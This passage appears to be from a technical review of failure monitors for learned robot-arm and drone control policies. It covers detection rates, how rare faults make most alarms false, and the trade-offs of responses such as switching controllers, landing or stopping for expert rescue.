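Mahato and Ren trained a simple probe on the policy's internal activity to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within failed runs, it ranked those steps above earlier ones 97 per cent of the time. This figure is inflated because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions. It fell to 69 per cent when the camera image shifted. Even in ordinary runs, the probe raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run, though some may have been justified, since many ordinary runs fail. Mahato and Ren also measured how much the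 policy's commands varied when they shifted the image slightly, but this measure identified the steps before a failure no better than guessing.

*EqC* checks its alarms against actual failures. Its policy starts from a random sequence of arm movements and improves it in small steps, each of which should raise a learned score by a predictable amount. The monitor compares the actual gains with the predicted ones and raises an alarm if the mismatch stays high over several rounds of planning. In simulated tests with ordinary scenes and seven kinds of altered scene, it caught 77.9 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 8.5 per cent of successful runs. An earlier method caught 61.3 per cent, with 10.2 per cent false alarms. The alterations included changes to things such as lighting, camera positions and instructions, but no broken joints.

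Misattribution may be especially hard to detect with some of these monitors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* uses two signs of trouble: inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress in the task. A policy that responds to a weak motor as if it were a steady headwind can still give consistent commands, so only the progress check might catch the error, and only after the machine has begun to fall behind.

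### How many alarms are real

Faults are much rarer in service than in tests, and this changes what an alarm means. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a drone has one fault per 10,000 flight hours. Its monitor detects 99 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of fault-free hours. Over 10,000 hours, it raises on average 0.99 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99}{0.99 + 99.99} \approx 0.0098.$$

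About one alarm in 100 is real. For half to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 10,000 hours. The cumulative-sum monitor in the first table could achieve that rate with a threshold of 20, but only if the noise is independent. The 2021 benchmark had false alarms on 10 per cent of steps, which would be 18,000 an hour at 50 steps a second.

The same effect applies to the robot arms. The accuracy figures for *EqC* imply that about 29 per cent of its test runs were failures, so roughly four in five alarms were real. If the policy improved until only 5 per cent of runs failed and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, only about a third of its alarms would be real.

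A monitor whose alarms are right one time in 100 can still be useful if the response causes little disruption. In the earlier gust example, backing off was the better choice whenever the probability of a fault exceeded 1 in 1,001. But landing after every alarm would mean about 100 unnecessary landings for each real fault.

A second test can filter out many of the false alarms. Suppose each alarm triggers a deliberate test command like those of Zhou and colleagues, and this test also detects 99 per cent of faults and wrongly reports a fault in 1 per cent of healthy machines. If the two tests make errors independently, about half of the alarms that the second test confirms are real. The errors may not be independent, because the same gust could cause an error in both tests.

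### What an alarm can trigger

An alarm helps only if there is still time to act on it. Zhou and colleagues simulate a 1.1 kg drone with two rotors on each side, about 21 cm apart. By their figures for its mass and inertia, if one rotor stops in a hover and the other three keep their thrust, the drone tips past 90 degrees in about a fifth of a second, or ten readings at 50 readings a second. A complete stop produces a large residual and should be quick to detect, but detection and correction must both fit into that fifth of a second. A partial loss of thrust leaves more time but is harder to detect.

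Switching to a simpler controller is the fastest option because another program can take over on the next step. Danesh and Fern describe an earlier system that switched when the learned policy's decisions no longer seemed reasonable. Switching helps only if the simpler controller can handle the broken machine. In the flight simulations by Giral and colleagues, the standard autopilot crashed far more often with a damaged wing than the randomized policy did, so switching to it would usually have made things worse. The new controller also has to start from whatever speed and tilt the fault has already caused.

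Slowing down reduces the force needed to turn and stop, which helps a drone with a weak rotor or a robot with a weak leg. But braking also needs force. A drone flying at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² stops in 10 metres. If a fault halves its braking, it needs 20 metres and cannot stop before an obstacle 15 metres away. Slowing down can be dangerous for an aircraft with wings, as it was for El Al 1862.

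**Landing** takes longer. A drone descending at 3 m/s from 30 metres needs ten seconds to land. Suppose one of its rotors is losing 5 percentage points of its thrust every second. The *MAVEN* drone could no longer hover without turning once a rotor had lost about 71 per cent of its thrust, so it would have to start descending before the loss reached 21 per cent. Its simulated tests suggest that its adaptive policy would still be flying almost perfectly at that point, so an alarm based on flight errors would come too late. To leave enough time to land, the alarm would have to respond to the policy's compensation for the lost thrust.

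**Stopping and asking for help** works best for machines that can safely stay still. Domberg and Schildbach suggest an emergency stop when the prediction error passes a threshold, which suits a robot arm but would make a drone fall. In *EqC*, a persistent alarm suspends the policy, an expert completes the task, and the policy then trains on the expert's actions. On a garment-folding task, 12 such rescues over two rounds of training raised the average success rate from 30 to 98 per cent. In another trial, the expert was an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had practised taking over from half-folded garments. After six of its rescues and one round of further training, the policy succeeded in all 20 test runs.

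A half-folded garment stays where it is while the expert works out what to do, but the falling drone in the earlier example left a person less than three seconds to take over.
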